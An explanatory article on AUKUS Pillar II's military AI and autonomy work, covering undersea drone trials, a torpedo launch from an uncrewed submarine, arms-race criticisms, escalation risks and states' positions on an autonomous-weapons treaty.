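# AUKUS Pillar II and military AI: the arms-race and autonomous-weapons criticisms

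## What Pillar II builds with AI and autonomy

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, announced in September 2021. The Australian Department of Defence divides it into two pillars. Under Pillar I, Australia acquires conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Under Pillar II, the three countries jointly develop other military technology in six areas: quantum technology, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons and defences against them, and autonomy and artificial intelligence. The department says Pillar II has "a particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives".

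Chinese officials, Australian critics such as the former prime minister Paul Keating, peace groups and campaigners against autonomous weapons object to AUKUS or to Pillar II specifically. Some say it feeds an arms race, and others say it produces weapons that no agreed rule governs. Both objections rest on claims about what the partners have built, and governments and journalists often describe joint and national projects together.

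### Basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States disagree on the exact definition. It helps to think of a scale:

1. Remote control: a person steers the vehicle and fires its weapon over a communications link.
2. Self-navigation: the vehicle finds its own way, but a person picks the target and gives the order to fire.
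3. Machine-proposed targets: software detects and tracks possible targets, and a person approves each attack.
4. Supervised autonomy: the machine selects and attacks, while a person watches and can stop it.
5. Unsupervised autonomy: the machine selects and attacks, and nobody is in a position to step in.

Only supervised and unsupervised autonomy meet the definition above. A drone submarine that steers itself for weeks does not meet it if a person must approve every shot. When officials or reporters call a vessel "autonomous", they often mean that it steers itself.

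International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in war. It requires people who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish combatants from civilians, to refrain from attacking when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. These duties fall on people, and much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns how people can fulfil them through a machine.

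"Human control" usually means the human judgement and ability to intervene that are considered necessary when using a weapon. People disagree about how much is needed. The standard in US policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while many campaigners want "meaningful human control", which they generally consider stricter.

States discuss autonomous weapons at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Decisions there need consensus, so one state can hold up a rule that nearly all the others want.

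### Trials from 2023 to 2025

The first joint AI trial took place on 28 April 2023 at Upavon in Wiltshire. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory organised it, and the British government announced it the following month as Pillar II work. British and Australian drones flew as a swarm, and AI models detected and tracked tanks and other armoured vehicles on the ground in real time. The government claimed that the partners were the first in the world to exchange AI models with one another in this way and to retrain them while the aircraft were in flight.

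The government described no weapon release. The software found and followed targets, as a system that proposes targets for human approval would, but there was no attack to approve. Still, finding and following a tank is the hard part of attacking one, so the trial is relevant to the autonomous-weapons objection. In-flight retraining raises a further difficulty, because if engineers can change a recognition model during a mission, their earlier tests may no longer describe the model in use.

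In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that their countries would use common AI algorithms on the P-8A Poseidon and other systems to process data from each country's sonobuoys, which are floating sonar sensors used to hunt submarines. All three countries fly the P-8A, a crewed patrol aircraft that drops sonobuoys. On the aircraft, the algorithms sort sound and the crew decides how to respond, so the algorithms at most propose targets. But in the same statement the ministers named precision targeting as one purpose of their joint AI work, alongside surveillance and protecting their own forces.

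Work at sea grew from 2024, when Maritime Big Play began. The Royal Navy (2025) describes the programme as a series of joint experiments and exercises that help the partners develop equipment and operate it together. The 2024 exercises centred on Jervis Bay in New South Wales, where crews from the three countries practised operating one another's uncrewed vessels and pooling the data to give commanders a live picture of the surrounding sea. The published aims concern surveillance and shared control, with no indication that the vessels chose targets.

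A year later, during the Talisman Sabre exercise, operators in Australia controlled a British uncrewed submarine, Excalibur. This is good evidence of remote operation, at least for that vehicle on that occasion. Other Pillar II trials at the exercise dealt with seabed warfare, operations on or against cables, pipelines and sensors on the sea floor. Commenting on those trials, Commodore Marcus Rose said he wanted to get such capabilities "to warfighting as quickly as possible" (Royal Navy, 2025).

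In Project Scylla, a British nuclear-powered submarine launched and recovered underwater vehicles in the Mediterranean. The Royal Navy (2025) says the vehicles are for reconnaissance, communications and seabed warfare, and that it is delivering the project through Pillar II. The second trial, covered in Naval News' *UK Royal Navy Completes 2nd Trial of SSN UUV Launch-and-Recovery Capability Development*, featured only the Royal Navy's boat. A Pillar II test therefore does not necessarily involve all three countries.

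### The first signature project

On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers met in Singapore and announced the first Pillar II "signature project", on uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs), which are underwater drones that are either remotely operated or autonomous. The partners are building the equipment the vehicles carry and the systems that connect them, rather than a common vehicle, with delivery starting in 2027.

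The fullest official description is the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026). It defines payloads as the systems a vehicle carries for its mission, "such as sensors, navigation or offensive capabilities". Enabling systems let vehicles share information and work with other crewed or uncrewed craft. In the first phase of delivery, each country develops its own payloads, each for a different type of effect, and makes them interchangeable so that the other two can fit them to their vehicles. In the second phase, the partners design and produce payloads jointly.

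The stated missions are these:

- protecting critical infrastructure on the seabed
- surveillance and reconnaissance
- strike
- logistics
- fighting submarines and surface ships
- countering mines
- electronic warfare
- manoeuvre in contested coastal waters

The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore* (2026) lists the same missions. Strike was therefore part of the project from the day it was announced, and critics have grounds in the text for calling it a weapons project. Most of the listed missions, however, need no weapon on the vehicle, so it is not only a weapons project. In July 2026, for example, the partners held Exercise Lanternfish, which the Royal Navy (2026) places under Pillar II and presents as practice in protecting undersea infrastructure, citing a Russian submarine's covert operations around the UK earlier in the year. *The first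 Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026), published in a newsletter on the partnership, describes six weeks of work off Australia in which the navies joined various autonomous vehicles and payloads into one surveillance network.

The British fact sheet on the signature project contains neither "AI" nor "autonomous", and the Australian Submarine Agency's account of the meeting does not mention AI either. The Australian Department of Defence lists AI and autonomy among Pillar II's technologies, but it lists undersea warfare separately and describes the signature project without reference to AI. Calling the project an AI weapons programme therefore goes beyond the governments' own descriptions, though the label has some basis. Vehicles that share information and work together under water will need a lot of software, and later official statements refer to "autonomous"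 undersea capabilities. But the texts of May 2026 do not establish what AI the payloads will contain, or whether any of it will affect the choice of targets.

They give just as little detail about human control. The UK government promises "common control systems" for the three countries' vehicles, which implies operators of some kind, but it does not specify what those operators must decide themselves. The project as a whole cannot be placed on the scale, because a sonar payload is not a weapon and a strike payload could sit almost anywhere from remote control upwards, depending on rules that the governments have not published.

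### The torpedo launch from Excalibur

Excalibur tested the strike mission within four months, launching a Mk 48 torpedo at a test range in Scotland on 13 September 2026. American and Australian submarines carry the Mk 48, a heavyweight torpedo, for use against ships and other submarines. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) describes the launch as the first time that either Britain or the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel. Rafidiarimanda points out, however, that Ukraine had already used armed uncrewed vessels, including underwater ones, against the Russian fleet.

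The torpedo was an exercise version, according to the US Navy account reported in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026), and Rafidiarimanda describes it as inert. The Prime Minister's Office calls the event a "live firing", which could suggest a warhead. The engineers wanted to prove that an American weapon and a British vehicle would work together mechanically, electrically and in software.

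The Prime Minister's Office places the launch within the AUKUS programme, and both Allison and Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) assign it to Pillar II. The launch is less closely linked to the signature project. Rafidiarimanda notes that a US Navy office approved the underlying effort, Project Broadsword, in February 2026, three months before the ministers announced the signature project. Excalibur is a British vehicle, unveiled by the Royal Navy (2025) as the result of a three-year national programme, Project Cetus, and described as a 12-metre experimental craft displacing 19 tonnes. The partners' joint work was fitting the weapon to it.

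The accounts do not establish how far a human controlled the launch. They describe the interfaces between torpedo and vehicle, but not whether an operator sent the order to fire or the vehicle released the torpedo at a point that engineers had programmed beforehand. Operators steered Excalibur from Australia in 2025, so remote control was possible, but they may not have used it for this launch. The accounts also include no claim that Excalibur found or chose a target. The evidence is compatible with remote control or self-navigation, and does not support a claim that the partners tested an autonomous weapon system.

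Naval Today reports that in the next phase, under Project CUTLASS, the US Navy and its partners will move to the Dive-XL, a vehicle from the American company Anduril, and will work on "command and control architectures, and tactical employment scenarios". The engineers therefore still have to work out who decides, and over what link. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* treats the firing as a sign of a shift from surveillance towards strike. The ministers had already put strike on the mission list in May, so the launch is better read as a first step in carrying out a stated plan. The arms-race criticism includes the question of whether armed underwater drones make escalation more likely.

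The release from the Prime Minister's Office has probably added to the confusion about AI because it covers both the torpedo firing and a new "AI and Autonomy partnership" under a headline about artificial intelligence. The office does not attribute the torpedo launch to AI. The partnership is between the British and American defence ministries and does not include Australia. The office says the partnership will build on AUKUS technology, but it is not a Pillar II project.

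### The October 2026 tests off California

Singsit's *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (2026) reports that the exercises moved to San Diego in October as Maritime Big Play Pacific, with both crewed and autonomous systems. The US Navy led the event, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Ocius Bluebottle diesel-hybrid participates in US exercise* (2026). Richard Marles and Pat Conroy call it "an AUKUS Pillar II exercise" in the Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026).

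The item most relevant to autonomy is software from DAS Ltd, a small British company, that assigns tasks within a fleet of underwater vehicles. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026), a reposted British government release, quotes Anthony Dunn of DAS as saying that the software lets the vehicles collaborate "with less reliance on C2 [command and control] orchestration" where communications are poor or an enemy has blocked them. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and sound carries little data, so an operator often cannot communicate with a submerged vehicle. A second British company, SEA Ltd, brought a tool that predicts how well underwater communications will perform in given conditions.

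In this case the developer does say that the software reduces central direction, but only in coordinating tasks, and Dunn did not mention weapons. The software belongs with self-navigation on the scale. It would matter far more if the tasks included attacks, because the software is useful where communications are poor, and a supervisor there could not call off an attack. Most of the other equipment in the news was for sensing. In early November, Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) announced more sensor payloads.

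### Ghost Shark, Ghost Bat and other national programmes

Two Australian machines that often come up in discussions of Pillar II are not Pillar II products. One is Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine that Anduril builds in New South Wales. The Australian government is buying a fleet of them for its own navy at a cost of A$1.7 billion, as part of a plan to spend up to A$5.8 billion over ten years on autonomous and uncrewed undersea warfare. But Ghost Shark took part in AUKUS trials before Australia decided to buy it, and Rafidiarimanda credits those trials with helping to bring about the purchase. Marles also describes the development of advanced payloads for it as work "under AUKUS Pillar II".

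The Defence Ministers say Ghost Shark and two other Australian vessels, Speartooth and Bluebottle, could remotely deliver payloads such as supply caches, aerial drones and sea mines. They add that some of the new payloads would go to San Diego but do not specify which, so it is unclear whether the partners tested mines there. They do not discuss human control.

Naval mines complicate the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Once someone has laid and armed a mine, a sensor sets it off when a suitable ship passes, with no further human action. Read literally, the definition covers such mines, though they are far older than AI. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons excludes them. An uncrewed submarine that lays mines could therefore count as delivering autonomous weapons under the literal definition, even if a person approved every step of the laying, but not under the directive.

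Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force to fly alongside crewed aircraft. It first flew in early 2021, more than six months before AUKUS existed, and it has no part in the undersea signature project. In December 2025 a Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile over South Australia. Boeing says the authorisation to engage came from a crewed E-7A command aircraft, which would place that shot below supervised autonomy. The public record of who approved the firing is clearer for this national programme than for the Excalibur launch.

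## The charge that Pillar II speeds up an arms race

Most people who accuse the AUKUS partners of fuelling an arms race are talking about the nuclear-powered submarines of Pillar I. Some mean AUKUS as a whole, and a few mean Pillar II. An objection to a submarine that can cross an ocean and lie in wait off another country's coast does not automatically apply to a drone that listens for intruders around a cable.

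### What Chinese officials have said

The Chinese government came closest to attacking Pillar II directly in April 2024, after reports that Japan might join AUKUS. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), said on 8 April that the partners were enlisting other countries and "escalating arms race in the Asia-Pacific". The next day a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in London answered a question about the defence ministers' statement that they were considering working with Japan on Pillar II projects. The spokesperson said such moves would "exacerbate arms race" and raise the risk of nuclear proliferation, the state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported.

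The proliferation part of that answer does not fit the proposal. Only Pillar I involves reactors, and Stephen Nagy, a political scientist in Tokyo, explained in BenarNews' *China, North Korea denounce Japan's involvement with AUKUS* that Japan could join Pillar II but would not join Pillar I. The arms-race part could still apply, since countries can compete in drones as well as submarines.

Other official statements are broader. Also on 9 April, a reporter asked Mao about a remark by Kurt Campbell, then US deputy secretary of state, linking AUKUS submarines to the Taiwan Strait. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Mao replied that the real purpose of AUKUS was to "incite bloc division and military confrontation". Later that month, Wu Qian of the Chinese Ministry of National Defense (2024) said China accepted normal military cooperation between countries but opposed alliances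 directed against it. In June 2025, while the Pentagon was reviewing AUKUS, Lin Jian of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed anything that worsens an arms race and described the partnership as cooperation on "nuclear submarines and other cutting-edge military technologies", which covers Pillar II without naming it.

The underwater drone project was announced on 30 May 2026. AUKUS does not appear in the transcripts of the foreign ministry's next three regular briefings, on 1, 2 and 3 June, although reporters asked about other speeches at the Singapore security conference that the three defence ministers had attended.

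Wang Chengwen (2026) did discuss the project in the military newspaper *China National Defence News* on 15 June, presenting it as compensation to Australia for changes to the submarine plan. Wang cited commentators who thought that cheap, long-lasting and easily mass-produced drones would make the seabed a high-risk battlefield, where misjudgement and conflict would be much more likely. This argument is more about accidents than an arms race, and some Western analysts also make it.

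By November 2026, Chinese writers were again focusing on submarines. Li Yue, in China Military Online's *With US, UK deploying nuclear submarines to Australia* (2026), wrote that the deployment of an American submarine to Australia would "inevitably trigger a regional arms race" because neighbouring countries might want such boats too. Du Tianqi and Yang Guangwei (2026), in the *Global Times*, summarised the Chinese position similarly and also tied it to nuclear submarines.

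### Keating and the Australian government

Paul Keating, the Labor prime minister from 1991 to 1996, is the best-known Australian opponent of AUKUS. At the National Press Club in March 2023, as The Conversation reported, he called the submarine agreement Labor's worst international decision since the First World War. He said China posed no threat to Australia, arguing that a real threat would mean an invasion fleet and that Australia would not need submarines to sink one. He described the agreement as the last shackle in a chain the United States had laid out to contain China.

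Keating criticised AUKUS again in an August 2024 television interview, saying it risked making Australia the "51st State" of an aggressive ally (Ransley, 2024, *Anthony Albanese says Paul Keating 'entitled to views' over latest AUKUS spray*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that the world had changed since Keating left office. Defence Minister Richard Marles called the description unfair.

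Bourke's *AUKUS* recounts a fuller answer that Marles gave in London the following month. Marles said diesel-electric submarines will become easier to detect in the 2030s and 2040s, so Australia needs nuclear-powered ones just to keep the capability that Keating's government had planned for with the Collins class. Keating rejected the comparison. He said the Collins was a defensive boat for keeping an enemy off the Australian coast and was not designed to operate as far away as China.

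In these remarks, Keating discussed submarines, sovereignty and American strategy. He made no argument about AI, so the remarks are no basis for counting him among the critics of Pillar II's AI work.

### Campaigners in Australia and Britain

*AUKUS Pillar 2* (2026), which Graham Holton wrote for the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper in September, does aim the arms-race charge at Pillar II. Holton reports that critics believe the work will increase military competition and "contribute to a regional arms race". As evidence, he cites the concern about autonomous weapons that the foreign ministers of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, expressed in 2025. He also points out that Singapore has set up an organisation to counter drones, Malaysia has an interceptor drone, and Vietnam is strengthening its anti-submarine forces.

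Holton does not connect any of these purchases to Pillar II, and he offers another explanation when he writes that the wars in Ukraine and Iran have shown drones to be essential. A government that had watched those wars would want defences against drones even without AUKUS.

The Peace and Security Forum, an Australian non-profit, opened a public inquiry on 2 June 2026, three days after the ministers announced the drone project. But Wang describes it as an inquiry into the submarines, covering their cost, their effect on Australian sovereignty and the handling of radioactive waste.

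In June 2026, the British campaign group ForcesWatch published *The AI arms race*. Despite its title, its main argument about escalation concerns the speed of targeting. Analysts once took days or weeks to check a target, which limited how fast a war could grow. Software that proposes hundreds of targets a day removes that delay. The group says American and Israeli forces reportedly struck 4,000 targets in the first four days of their war on Iran, while the coalition against Islamic State struck a little over 3,000 in six months. These figures show that militaries can now bomb faster, but they are not evidence of machines starting a fight by accident, because the American and Israeli governments had decided to attack Iran.

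### How one side's weapons prompt the other's

The arms-race charge rests on what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. A state arms because it feels unsafe. Its neighbour sees the weapons but cannot be sure what the state intends, so it plans for the worst and arms too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up better armed but no safer, even if neither wanted to attack.

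Officials in the Pacific often speak in terms that fit an arms race. In July 2026 China told Australia that it would test a missile over the Pacific, and the Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Doorstop, Suva, Fiji* (2026) records Penny Wong's complaint that China's rapid build-up lacked "transparency and reassurance as to intent". Marine Link's *Australia* (2025) reports that Marles had spoken the previous November of the "biggest military build-up in the world today". Sky News' *AUKUS nations to develop underwater drones through defence pact* (2026) reports that at the Singapore conference in May 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, referred to "rightful alarm" about the build-up.

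Chinese officials also call their own country's forces defensive and doubt that the other side's are. In October 2026 China's foreign ministry rejected another of Marles's warnings when a reporter asked about it, and told Australia to stop making irresponsible remarks, according to the news site China.com (2026). In April 2024 Mao had called China's defence policy defensive and, in the same answer to the press, accused the United States of seeking "unilateral military advantage" with missiles near China.

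The dilemma is milder when a state can tell its neighbour's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. Keating and Marles were arguing about this distinction when they disagreed over whether the new submarines continue the purpose of the Collins class. The distinction is harder to draw for Pillar II's drones because their payloads are interchangeable. A vehicle that carries sonar one month could carry a weapon the next, and a Chinese officer tracking it might be unable to tell which. This is probably the best reason for applying the arms-race charge to Pillar II in particular, though none of the critics quoted above mentions it.

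### The deterrence reply

Supporters of Pillar II answer that the race is already under way and that the partners are behind. *AUKUS Pillar Two*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the "race to develop and deploy emerging technologies" will be decisive in the competition with China. It cites an assessment by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that China led in 19 of 23 technologies relevant to Pillar II. The institute's ranking counts influential research papers, so it measures scientific strength and is only a rough guide to military power.

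*Impact and effort* (2026), from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, turns this into a plan. It argues that because China has more ships, missiles and troops, and the partners cannot build enough crewed ships in time, they should "buy back mass" with large numbers of autonomous vehicles cheap enough to lose. It proposes starting with swarms, under a Pillar II version of Replicator, an American programme that aimed to field thousands of drones. It quotes Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, who considers AI-enabled uncrewed systems the only way to recover mass within four or five years.

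The purpose is to deter China, whose leaders will not order an attack if they expect it to fail or to do China too much harm. Deterrence can work even while both sides keep arming, so this reply addresses the fear of war better than the charge of an arms race. A force designed to offset China's numbers also gives China a reason to increase them or to build cheap swarms of its own.

The two sides differ mainly in how they read Chinese intentions, which drone purchases do little to reveal. If China's leaders are considering an attack and watching for weakness, restraint by the partners could encourage them. But if they are arming mostly out of fear, new allied weapons will confirm that fear.

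It is also unclear how much deterrence Pillar II provides so far. In January 2026 the United States Studies Centre acknowledged a widespread complaint that the programme was a "solution in search of a problem". In September, on the fifth anniversary of AUKUS, Edel (2026) judged in *AUKUS Turns Five* that the partnership as a whole had built the "scaffolding for deterrence" but still had to prove that it would work.

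### Machine speed and accidents

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, raised a separate danger in June 2026 in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*. He is worried about escalation within minutes, rather than an arms race that builds up over years. An autonomous system in contested waters could misread a signal, or provoke another platform into an unintended response, faster than human operators could react. Afterwards, people might struggle to establish whether the action was deliberate, accidental or caused by a fault.

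A concrete case might run as follows:

1. An allied drone is watching a seabed cable in waters that two countries dispute. Its software mistakes the sound of a Chinese survey vehicle for an attack on the cable.
2. The drone closes in and switches on its active sonar, which sends out loud pulses.
3. A Chinese vessel nearby detects the pulses. Warships use active sonar to fix a target's position before firing, so the vessel's crew, or its software, treats them as preparation for an attack and disables the drone.
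4. The drone's operators learn only that it has gone silent. They do not know why it moved, and the Chinese commander does not know whether anyone told it to.
5. Each government has to choose a response before engineers can recover the vehicle and read its records, if they ever can.

Unlike a crewed submarine, the drone has no captain aboard who could hesitate at the second step or explain the decision afterwards. Lost contact does as much harm in this example as fast computing, because underwater drones are slow and the operators might have had several minutes to intervene if they had known what was happening.

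How bad the outcome could be depends on what the software is allowed to do without a person's approval. A drone with only sensors can cause a confrontation but cannot sink anything. One that carries torpedoes but needs a person's order to fire should do nothing if it loses its link to its operators. The worst outcome requires a vehicle that is allowed to attack without such an order, and it is unknown whether any vehicle in the project will be. Mako calls the project's payloads "AI-enabled", which goes beyond the governments' descriptions. ForcesWatch's "flash war" scenario also assumes that both sides have machines that can attack without waiting for people.

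Using uncrewed vehicles can also make a crisis easier to calm. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it within days. Nobody had died, so neither government was under much pressure to retaliate. But commanders may be more willing to seize or shoot at an uncrewed vehicle, so small incidents could become more common even if each is easier to contain.

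Mako does not oppose the project, which he says strengthens the partners' undersea awareness and strike options, but he argues that governance lags behind. He warns that engineers may update AI components faster than anyone can validate them. He adds that because the three countries certify software differently and share data unevenly, the same system might behave differently in different navies. He wants the partners to agree when an autonomous system may operate without direct oversight, and to set up rapid channels for use after an incident.

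Rules among the three partners would help with the first two steps of the example, but the later steps need contact with China. Mako suggests regional talks on notification and incident reporting, and one channel already exists. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed the two countries' rules for safe encounters at sea and in the air, according to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense (2026). The ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, gave no details when asked which new measures they had discussed, so it is unknown whether uncrewed vehicles came up.

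### Would Chinese programmes have come anyway?

For the partners' own forces, "accelerates" is simply accurate. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) describes the drone project as part of a commitment to "accelerate the development and delivery of advanced capabilities". A race needs someone else to speed up as well, and the critics would have to show that Pillar II caused it. Several kinds of evidence could do so:

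- a change in Chinese spending or deployments that follows a Pillar II milestone and departs from the earlier trend
- Chinese plans or military writings that give Pillar II as the reason for a programme
- Chinese equipment that makes sense mainly as an answer to Pillar II, rather than to the US Navy in general or to Taiwan
- slower Chinese progress in similar technologies that Pillar II does not cover

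The timing shows that the main Chinese programmes did not begin as a response to AUKUS. China paraded a large uncrewed submarine, the HSU-001, in October 2019, two years before AUKUS. The research lead that CSIS cites dates from June 2023, two months after Pillar II's first joint AI trial, which is too short a time to build such a lead. Pillar II may still have made existing programmes larger or faster since then.

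More recent evidence also points to other motives. Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026), a Russian state outlet, reported in June that Chinese forces had increasingly used underwater drones and seabed sensor networks in their exercises around Taiwan, to build a barrier against outside intervention. Such a barrier would work against AUKUS navies, but China would want it for a war over Taiwan with or without Pillar II. Taiwan is arming too. At the ministry's November briefing, a reporter cited a Taiwanese plan to build 1,320 explosive drone boats by the end of 2031.

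Chinese officials do not say that they are reacting to Pillar II. Chen told the same briefing that China modernises its forces according to its own security needs and "never" engages in an arms race. He also announced that the air force's display at the Zhuhai air show in December would include a section on uncrewed combat. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). If he is right, China would have developed military AI without Pillar II, though governments building such systems have an interest in calling the trend irreversible. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reported that in October another Chinese official, Sun Xiaobo, urged countries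 to avoid an AI arms race and not to seek "absolute military superiority" through AI.

These denials are weak evidence of what Chinese planners do. The documents that would settle the question are secret, and planners can respond to weapons they expect as well as to those already in service. It is therefore unclear whether Pillar II has sped up any Chinese programme.

If, as China officially holds, AUKUS worsens an arms race in which China takes no part, the other participants must be countries such as Japan. Sputnik relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo that officials in Tokyo had begun to consider uncrewed submarines armed with torpedoes and mines, possibly with AI for autonomous operation. The report came four weeks after the AUKUS ministers announced their own project, which suggests a possible link. But the stated purpose was to strengthen Japan's defences on its Pacific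 side, and Japan has reasons unrelated to AUKUS to want such vessels, including the growth of the Chinese navy.

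## The charge that the partners build autonomous weapons while resisting a treaty

Campaigners against autonomous weapons accuse the AUKUS partners of developing such weapons together while opposing a treaty that would limit them.

### The campaigners' case

SafeGround, an Australian non-profit, coordinates the national branch of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 240 organisations. It linked AUKUS to autonomous weapons less than three months after the leaders announced the partnership. McNabb (2021) warned in *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate* that the pact would tie Australian defence to the goals of two countries that were advancing these weapons.

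Matilda Byrne, who leads the Australian campaign, made the fullest version of the argument in February 2026. Byrne, in *Red Lines & AI Warfare*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The three countries develop military autonomy together, for instance in the Maritime Big Play exercises.
2. All three reject a new treaty on autonomous weapons.
3. Without one they share no rule on human control, and each can interpret IHL in its own way.
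4. They are therefore working in an "unregulated environment", with no agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons.

Byrne's best evidence of joint weapons work is a government list of equipment from the 2024 exercise, which includes OWL-B, a "long-range loitering strike glider" (a drone that can wait over an area before attacking). She does not say whether it was armed or chose any targets. Her other examples mostly come from outside Pillar II. They include Ghost Bat and a private Australian company's armed ground vehicle, which uses another firm's targeting software. These examples show where Australian industry is heading, but not what the partners have agreed to build.

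International humanitarian law applies to every weapon, so "unregulated" is too strong. But the partners have published no common rule on when a person must approve an attack by a Pillar II system. Even Gerald Mako, who supports the drone project, sees a gap. Writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he urges the Australian Defence Force to adopt an explicit doctrine on meaningful human control. The doctrine would define when a person must intervene, and engineers would test it under poor communications and with ambiguous contacts.

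SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) describes a treaty that would require states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control, such as weapons whose area and time of operation nobody can limit. It would allow other autonomous weapons under certain conditions.

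Such a treaty would probably not outlaw the undersea project. A drone that hunts warships by their sound targets vessels, so the ban on targeting people might not cover it, even though warships have crews. If the drone were allowed to attack while roaming out of contact for weeks, the ban on uncontrollable weapons might apply. It could be legal if it had a small patrol area, a short mission and a narrow list of targets.

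In Britain, the campaign group Article 36 makes a similar complaint about the government, without mentioning AUKUS. Its *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that Keir Starmer told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that militaries were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and promised British leadership. A year later, 42 states declared that draft rules on autonomous weapons were ready for negotiation, but Britain did not join them.

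The draft came from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons. Its Dutch chair had produced successive versions, known as the rolling text, since 2024. The version the 42 states supported called for "appropriate human judgement and control". It did not ban weapons that target people, which Article 36 considers a serious omission.

### New Zealand's question

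New Zealand already has the kind of policy that campaigners want from Australia. In 2021 its disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, announced support for new, legally binding prohibitions and limits on autonomous weapons. Inside Government reported that he called the prospect of delegating the decision to take a human life to machines "abhorrent". Two years later Jeremy Moses, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, asked whether joining Pillar II would fit that policy.

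Whether New Zealand could take part without contradicting Twyford's words depends on the project. Software that sorts sonar signals for an aircraft's crew would raise no obvious difficulty, nor would a drone that monitors a cable. A payload that could attack without human approval would be hard to reconcile with his words, but New Zealand might not know whether the payload it was helping to develop could do this. It could make published rules on human control a condition of joining, though as a small country joining late it might have little bargaining power.

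New Zealand has not joined so far. The New Zealand Institute of International Affairs' *Is NZ defence and intelligence policy aligning with AUKUS* attributes successive governments' caution partly to public concern about autonomous weapons. It also notes that the drones, surveillance and data systems New Zealand plans to buy closely match Pillar II's priorities. The country still seeks binding international rules on autonomous weapons, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

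### How the partners and China compare

Byrne places the three partners in a "small handful" of countries that reject the need for a treaty. But the partners have behaved differently from one another, and China's position differs from all of theirs.

| | Australia | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New treaty** | Says existing law is enough | Sees no need for one | Opposes one | Supports one in principle, when conditions are ripe |
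| **Human control** | Life-and-death decisions must never be left to machines | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Would ban only a narrow class of weapons that act without human control |
| **Statement of 42 states, September 2025** | Did not join | Did not join | Did not join | Did not join |
| **General Assembly resolution, late 2025** | In favour | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | Abstained |

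The treaty China supports would barely restrict its own military. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control for the entire task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning. If the ban covers only weapons with all five, few militaries would want what it prohibits. The ban would then not cover a drone that chose its own targets, as long as its operators could recall it.

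The General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the 2025 resolution on 6 November, with 156 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Byrne confirms that Australia voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records the later vote in the full Assembly as 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against and China abstained.

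States could vote for the resolution without supporting a treaty. It asked CCW members to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations" but did not ask them to begin negotiating. Australia and several other states added that any negotiations must take place in the CCW and must not prejudge the nature of the outcome, which left room for a voluntary code.

Support for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution on autonomous weapons has stayed at about the same level. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records 166 votes in favour and 3 against in the full Assembly that year. In 2026, 163 states backed the resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

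The partners also split over a separate 2025 resolution on AI in the military domain, which set up only informal exchanges in Geneva. Australia co-sponsored it, while the United States was one of five countries to vote against it.

Australia and Britain are closer to each other than to the United States. In May 2025 they and 19 other countries made a joint statement, which the United States did not join. The Australian Mission to the United Nations published it as *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The statement said that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, and that a process outside the GGE would move the work "backwards rather than forwards". Article 36 thinks the purpose was to stop states from discussing the matter anywhere but Geneva.

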